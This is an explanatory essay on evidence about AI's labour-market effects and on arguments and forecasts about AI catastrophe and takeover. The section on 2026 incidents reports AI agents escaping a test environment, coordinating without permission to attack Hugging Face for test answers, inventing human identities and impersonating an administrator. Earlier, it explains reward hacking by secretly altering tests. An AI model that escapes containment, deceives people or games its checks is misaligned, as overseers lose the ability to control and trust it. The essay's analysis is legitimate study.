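The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If higher rates cost customer service 4% of its jobs and plumbing none, they explain 4 of the 11 points. Pandemic hiring can also explain part of the fall. If customer service had 90,000 young workers in 2019 and then hired 10,000 more because people were shopping from home, the fall to 92,000 reverses most of a temporary boom. Outsourcing is harder to rule out, because work that can be done on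 a laptop is easier both to move abroad and to give to AI.

Researchers can look for these effects by checking whether the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT's release, comparing only otherwise similar occupations, or comparing young and experienced workers in the same occupation. None of these checks can rule out every other cause.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and divides occupations into fifths by exposure.

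They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

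The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed occupations, although the records omit bonuses and shares.

The strongest evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and the link was steadily weaker for older workers. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't obviously predict that pattern.

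Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested how far other differences between occupations could account for the gap. For these tests they used firms with records back to 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
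| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Accounting for interest rates makes no difference to the decline, partly because the occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and might not capture how the increases of 2022 affected office work. Researchers using online profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained much more of the decline than it does in ADP's records.

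Controlling for education halves the gap, but it is unclear why. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the control might remove part of AI's real effect. It might also correctly remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The timing of the decline also makes it harder to attribute to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points, and the first 13 of those were lost by November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The decline averaged more than 5 points a year before ChatGPT and a little under 5 a year since, so it did not speed up when AI arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if a boom were merely ending, the decline should have stopped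 once employment returned to its old level, but it continued for more than three years, well after interest rates had peaked.

A general hiring slowdown could also affect these workers most. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later. When employers stop hiring, nobody replaces the 25-year-olds who turn 26, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks even if AI has no effect. But the same gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and, less reliably, among workers aged 18 to 21, which suggests the slowdown is not the whole explanation.

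The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much larger among ADP's clients, at 13 points, than in a national survey, which shows a gap of about 2 points with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where changes in the survey's weighting explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence of a large change in some office work, but a poor estimate for all young Americans.

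Other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026), by contrast, found job growth in the occupations that young graduates usually enter. Both findings can be true if employers fill those jobs with older people.

### Danish workplaces that use chatbots

Exposure shows only where employers could use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared actual users with non-users in Denmark. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

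Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day earned no more as a result. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable people who didn't use them, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out.

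In Denmark, too, the number of young workers fell in several occupations exposed to AI. If AI had caused this, the decline should have been steeper at the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged staff to use it, but it was not. Even if all of those workplaces had experienced the largest decline consistent with the data, that would explain less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of employment.

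The work itself did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, though people often change jobs because they have found better-paid work.

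The study's records end in December 2024, about a year before coding agents became reliable, so it can't show how today's AI affects employment. Its comparison between workplaces is also limited, because about 40% of workers at those that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, although only 7% did so daily.

### Yale's tracking of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. Large-scale automation should reduce the share of people in the jobs at greatest risk, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, but the researchers found broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

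The Yale Budget Lab study's main measure is a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If office workers fall from 60% to 57% of the workforce and all other workers rise from 40% to 43%, the index is 3. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI became widespread.

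In mid-2026, the Budget Lab still found no link between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Occupations had shifted somewhat more in the months after ChatGPT's release than they did when computers spread in the 1980s or the internet in the 1990s. Charter, a publication about work, quotes the researchers' warning that they can't determine what will happen next.

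### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard | Yale Budget Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark | United States |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users of chatbots | The mix of occupations now and earlier |
| Main result | 19% shortfall among young workers | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours | No major break |
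| What it could mistake or miss | Other causes that affect office jobs | Effects shared by users and non-users | Changes in a small group |

A large decline in employment among young workers would barely affect Yale's index. In ADP's records, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those occupations is at most about 1% of all jobs. If employers gave the same jobs to older people, the index would not change.

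The disagreement with the Danish study is more serious. Both studies found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but only the Danish one could check whether the decline was steeper where employers had adopted AI, and it was not. This is evidence against AI as the cause, at least until the end of 2024. But employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. If adopters and non-adopters did this equally, the decline would show up in comparisons between occupations but not between workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility.

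Researchers can't yet repeat the Danish comparison with official US data. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) explains that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and don't link the answers to what happens to the firms' workers.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the ADP study. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that heavy AI use reduced real wage growth by 6.7% after 2023 but had no detectable effect on employment. It could have found no employment effect because it looked at whole occupations, in which young workers are a small minority. The wage result is hard to attribute to AI because the largest effects were among low-paid service workers, whose pay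 had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed anyway.

### The figures of November 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that counts people as unemployed only if they have no work and have recently looked for some, so it excludes a graduate who takes a café job or returns to university. The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers, and a change of 6,000 is far smaller than that survey's margin of error. Together, the figures show that hiring had stalled without mass unemployment, but they don't show the cause.

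Amodei's forecast of unemployment as high as 20% has therefore not come true so far, but the five years he allowed run until 2030.

Researchers find a larger effect when they count jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. They estimate that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the US would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

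The fall since 2023 is a direct count, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the growth rate assumed for employment. Assuming growth half a percentage point a year faster adds about 1.2 million missing jobs over seven years. *Three Million Missing Jobs* (Levanon, 2026), by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, estimates twice as many, using the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and a somewhat broader group of jobs. Neither estimate separates AI from other causes, and the report with the 1.5 million figure mentions two: higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

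Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count could overstate the layoffs AI caused, because some of the cuts may not have happened and a company may find it more flattering to cite AI than weak sales. It could also greatly understate AI's total effect on jobs, because it leaves out jobs that disappeared when employers didn't replace people who left.

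Announced job cuts vary too much from month to month to show a trend in what AI can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings must largely reflect when a few big companies announced their plans, since AI did not become far less capable between May and October.

Goldman Sachs also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022. Subtracting one number from the other would not give AI's net effect, because they cover different periods and only one depends on what employers say. Earlier in 2026, the bank estimated that AI replaces about 25,000 jobs a month and creates about 9,000 by making workers more productive. IBTimes UK reports the net loss as 16,000 jobs a month, or about 190,000 a year. The yearly loss is roughly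 0.1% of American jobs, and the estimate depends on Goldman's assumptions about which industries AI affects.

In an OECD survey cited in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it. About 11% had cut staff in the past year, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since growing companies may be more likely to buy it.

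### Productivity

If AI lets fewer people do the same work, output per worker should rise. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (February 2026) reported signs of this in the main white-collar industries, which produce more than 40% of US output with about 20% of US workers. Their employment had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while their output kept growing, so output per worker had risen. Levanon argues that these industries have become the main source of a productivity surge in the whole economy.

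The productivity surge may have causes other than AI. Employment in these industries peaked in the month ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the decline. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic could also let some of them go without producing less, which would raise their productivity even if they never used AI. To attribute part of the surge to AI, researchers would need to show that output per worker rose more at companies that used AI heavily than at similar companies that did not.

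Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or less than 0.7% in total. Goldman Sachs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, but sets no date. The two measures also differ slightly, as Acemoglu's is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If Acemoglu is right, AI's effect would be too small to notice in national statistics, whereas a 15% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.4 points a year.

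AI's benefits could also arrive late. When companies adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which add little to measured output. Productivity can therefore stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. Computers spread through offices long before economists could find their effect in national statistics. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces were at a similar stage in 2024. This is plausible, but productivity figures would also be weak if AI turned out to be less useful than people hoped.

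### Why totals can stay calm while AI improves quickly

Even large gains for individual users can be small in national figures. If a quarter of all workers use AI and each saves two hours of a 40-hour week, the economy saves 1.25% of its working hours. If that gain builds up over three years, it adds about 0.4% a year to productivity, and less if people use some of the time for work of little value. Normal variation in the statistics could easily hide a gain of that size.

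Companies can also reduce staff without dismissing anyone. If a company with 1,000 employees stops hiring and 10% of its staff leave each year, it will have 810 employees after two years. People who would have applied for the unfilled jobs look elsewhere, so unemployment may rise only slightly.

AI can become much more capable while most employers change little, because they still have to learn which work they can trust it with and reorganise around it. Goldman Sachs estimates that only 25% of US business establishments use AI at all.

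Because of this delay, stable employment totals are also weak evidence that large losses won't come later. If AI eliminated 0.1% of jobs in one year and twice as many in each year after that, losses would be only 0.8% in the fourth year but 3.2% in the sixth. There is no evidence in the employment record that losses are doubling in this way, but national totals would look much the same for the first few years even if they were.

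## What the evidence says about catastrophe

Employment records are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, whether or not AI caused the fall in hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which people who disagreed about that risk looked for developments that would change their minds. AI's near-term economic effects didn't seem to matter much to either side. Participants cared more about whether AI systems had acquired dangerous abilities and whether researchers could control them.

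The most debated catastrophe is an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who objects is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. Even if nobody died, people would lose the power to govern themselves.

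### From faster progress to catastrophe

The argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk has four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, its aims differ from theirs, it gains the means to act on those aims, and institutions respond too late.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, argues that AI could become much more capable because nothing makes it stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a better guide to AI progress in mathematics than in running a company.

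An aim, in this argument, is a result that a system reliably works towards, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. Companies shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by secretly altering the tests. If the company penalises the cheating it catches, it still rewards the cheating it misses, so the agent may learn to hide its cheating better. Researchers call a mismatch between a system's aims and its developers' intentions misalignment.

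A misaligned system could have reason to resist correction, because people who interfere might lower its score. According to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, Christiano warned in September 2026 that this kind of training could in theory lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and conceal their actions. In his lectures two months later, he said AI might have an advantage over people in hacking, political persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

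Christiano also expects institutions to react too slowly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises his view that companies' methods of assessing risk would probably not reveal a loss of control until it was too late. Even a company that noticed in time might find it risky to stop, because its security is too weak to prevent somebody from stealing the model or the methods for building it during the delay.

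The steps depend on the pace of progress to different degrees:

| Step | What faster progress changes |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | When this happens, but not necessarily whether it does |
| Its aims differ from people's | Little directly, since the cause is how companies train models, but researchers have less time to find a remedy |
| It gains the means to act on them | Dangerous skills arrive sooner, but people still decide how much access to give AI |
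| Institutions respond too late | A great deal, since laws, audits and security take time to improve |

Growth in the time horizon gives a rough idea of how much the speed of response matters. If a safeguard takes a year to develop, the agents it must contain will by then complete tasks 3.3 times as long as when work on it began at METR's older growth rate, or ten times as long at the newer one.

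Slower progress would therefore make catastrophe less likely without refuting the argument. Bensinger and colleagues would be moderately surprised if AI that surpasses every human were still two decades away, but their claims about its goals would apply just as much even then.

### Power, defences and the cost of fear

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system lie in the world around it. If so, a system can be very capable and still have little power. Some sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project similarly argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The project's two groups disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

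Those who fear a takeover answer that AI could get much of its power from people, by persuading them or by being useful enough that they give it access. They also think sufficiently capable AI could overcome physical obstacles. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mother Jones, expects systems that emerge from a self-improvement loop to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity very easily. Nobody can test that claim on today's models. The objection that capability alone doesn't give AI power weakens as people let agents do more without checking and approving their actions.

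Defences can improve along with AI. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that every leading company's safety plan already relies on AI, for example to monitor agents, secure computers and study how models work. He also points out that when AI finds a flaw in software, people can repair a weakness that already existed and that a hostile government may have known about.

But people usually improve defences by learning from failures, and after a successful AI takeover they could not try again. A monitoring system built from a model similar to the agent it monitors might also miss the same things. Christiano considers the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks nobody can count on any of them yet.

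Ball also objects that fear of uncontrollable AI could itself do harm. He worries that governments will treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, hold back medical research, and ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. Safety research would suffer too, since it depends on the same tools. A government could later reverse a mistaken slowdown, but people who might have benefited from a delayed treatment could die in the meantime.

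Ball wants people to keep practical control of AI development, and he supports outside audits, independent evaluators inside companies and public reports of serious incidents. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until security and oversight are good enough for them to stop safely later. Both want human control, but they disagree about how likely people are to lose it and how much progress is worth giving up to prevent that.

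### Agents that broke out of their tests

The most striking public evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from three incidents in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the best known. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability when the model's agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered only days later that its agents were responsible.

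Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that when she joined the independent investigation, she had imagined a few agents escaping separately. In fact, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat. About 700 of them worked together on the attack.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes the other two incidents. Agents in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to deceive people. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to cooperate on tasks, sometimes under a name that imitated an administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it.

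These incidents are good evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways their developers never intended, cooperate without permission, and escape notice for a while. They support the parts of the argument about aims and slow institutions. They are not evidence that the agents were hostile to people or had any plan beyond their tasks. Christiano himself says the attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, but that the agents neither treated humans as obstacles nor tried to take over completely.

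The circumstances also made the attack more likely. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards and may have set up the test environment badly. Astral Codex Ten lists these points but argues that they don't make the behaviour harmless, because doing a task in a way nobody wanted is what people mean by misalignment. Moody objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a person and obscures other issues, but someone who agrees can still worry about what the software did.

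Nobody can calculate the chance of a takeover from three incidents. None of them was an attempted takeover, and the public doesn't know how many similar agents ran without causing trouble. But the attack did change at least one economist's mind. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) explains that he had opposed slowing AI down while the case for it was only theoretical, and had argued that people should act once real signs of harm appeared. After reading the investigators' analysis, he decided that those signs had appeared.

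### The warnings of autumn 2026

The warnings of November 2026 were based on these incidents and on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this finding that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position.

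Christiano told his audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. He cited the prospect of automated AI research, the tendency of models to cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Capability also depends on training compute, whose growth had not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Like Kwa, she allows for the limited supply of chips for experiments. If those chips matter as much as researchers' labour, that labour must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of the gain in algorithms. New ideas also get harder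 to find, so she puts the present figure at perhaps ten times. If the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

These three assessments are not independent. All three people rely heavily on the same METR report. Anthropic redacted most of the report's key evidence, and Cotra did not see the full version even though she works at METR. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post before she published it. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about extinction as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

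In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Many sceptics accept that AI research may be automated soon but expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay superintelligence. METR's report contains no evidence against that view.

Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably ran far more experiments than before. In one model, having twice the expected computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. A sevenfold gain in researchers' speed would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates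 that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. However, the answers don't count any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Many people, including Tadepalli, thought it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest models score very well. If better internal AI were now decisive, a company with weaker models should have found it hard to catch up.

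Tom Davidson of Forethought takes a middle position. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Naam doubts even the shorter timetable for automation, because the forecasts rely on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI achieves in practice.

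Neither side's figures on the speed of AI progress are much evidence of what a superhuman system would aim for. Someone could accept Cotra's whole calculation and still think the danger is small if they trusted companies to keep such a system under control.

### What the probability estimates measure

People often compare estimates of "AI risk" that refer to different events. Mowshowitz separates the date when AI gains some ability from the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, the point at which AI is visibly in charge, and the point at which everyone is dead. He considers it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control in 2027. The best-known estimates differ in the same way:

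| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies develop AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, as his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel reports | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | One in three |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI | AI wipes out humanity | 10% within 20 years, 10–20%, or more than 50%, on different occasions |
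| AI researchers in a large survey | Human extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Median of 5–10% |

Christiano's one-in-three figure is the chance that AI will be *able* to overthrow a government, not that it will do so. His 50% estimate assumes the fastest possible development, and he hopes the actual risk is much lower. He adds that no model or set of past cases can produce a reliable number, so any estimate is a subjective opinion.

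Hinton's estimates show how unstable such opinions can be. Bensinger and colleagues quote both his 10% and his "more than 50%", while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives 10–20%. The 10% estimate is limited to 20 years and the others may not be, which could explain part of the difference.

The survey figures come from Grace and colleagues (2024). Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that the median ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was phrased, so respondents evidently had no precise probability in mind. The mean was higher, at 15–20%, because some people gave very large numbers. For example, if nine researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16%.

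The result of any such survey also depends on who replies. Suppose it goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 put the risk at 20% and 700 put it at 2%. Their average is 7.4%. If 30% of the more worried group reply but only 10% of the others do, the survey's average will be 12.1%. Indifferent researchers might be less likely to answer a long questionnaire about AI's future, but those who find the topic silly might reply just to disagree.

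The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI. It is much weaker evidence of the actual risk, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting how governments and armies will respond to it.

### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute's project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

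Each group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the groups' estimates shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its own. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement.

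The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. Both put about a 90% chance on AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Suppose powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving, and catastrophe then requires three further things. If each has a 60% chance, the total risk is about 19%. If each has an 11% chance, the total is 0.12%, about 160 times lower. The participants did not calculate their estimates this way, but the example shows how moderate disagreements about several steps can produce a very large gap in the total.

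The project also looked for decisive questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. If no such abilities were found despite years of progress, the concerned group would be reassured. Otherwise, the two groups' best questions mostly differed. The concerned group's were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power.

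Even one of the best questions is expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The researchers point out that if a single answer could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The incidents of 2026 partly provide the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. The agents escaped containment and cooperated without permission, but they did so to get test answers, and it is debatable whether that counts as seeking power. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) reported the project's results in a scientific journal before these incidents. The project's 22 participants gave their estimates in 2023, when AI agents could do very little, so those estimates are out of date as an assessment of the risk.

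The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years, the median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant chose 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 was therefore about pace. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

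## Surveys, forecasts and why people judge the pace differently

The Forecasting Research Institute chose those 22 participants because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common each view is. Larger surveys can, but the best-known ones ask whether AI is developing *too* fast, not how fast it is developing.

### What the public means by "too fast"

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted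 the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing it with the speed at which they think society can or should change. A truck driver in Minnesota told reporters that he could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He could say AI is moving too fast even if he expected those trucks to be 20 years away, and somebody who expects superintelligence next year would give the same answer.

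*VET* (Morris, 2026) proposes separating three questions that people mix together when they talk about AI: whether it is good or bad, how well it works, and where it is heading. An investor who wants AI to speed up and a campaigner who wants to stop it may agree about how well it works and where it is heading, and disagree only about whether it is good.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring opinion about speed. In March, a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But this measures surprise, which depends on how fast they had expected AI to develop.

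The answers on offer also affect the result. Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a separate figure for people who were not sure:

| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
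| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

Opinion seems not to have moved. But if we exclude people who were not sure, 75% of Pew's respondents chose "too fast", and concern seems to have fallen by September. We can't tell from the two polls which reading is right.

### What experts and skilled forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 think tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

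The panel's most quoted number is 23%, the experts' answer to a question about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario matched events better than a slow or a moderate one. The institute first presented the answer as the probability of the scenario. Readers pointed out the mistake, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its report.

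The 23% figure is a forecast of what share of the panel will choose "rapid", and it can't be turned into a probability that rapid progress will happen. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. The figure does suggest that experts in 2025 expected "rapid" to be a minority view in 2030.

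The institute asked about the pace of progress again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours? (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
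| What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (share saying yes) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on the first question, so describing experts as believers in fast progress and forecasters as doubters is no longer a good summary. Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their estimates of how important AI would be in 2040. Experts now gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did.

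The panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than AI companies do. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast was a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave exactly those answers would reach an overall 50% chance only in the late 2050s, because of the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

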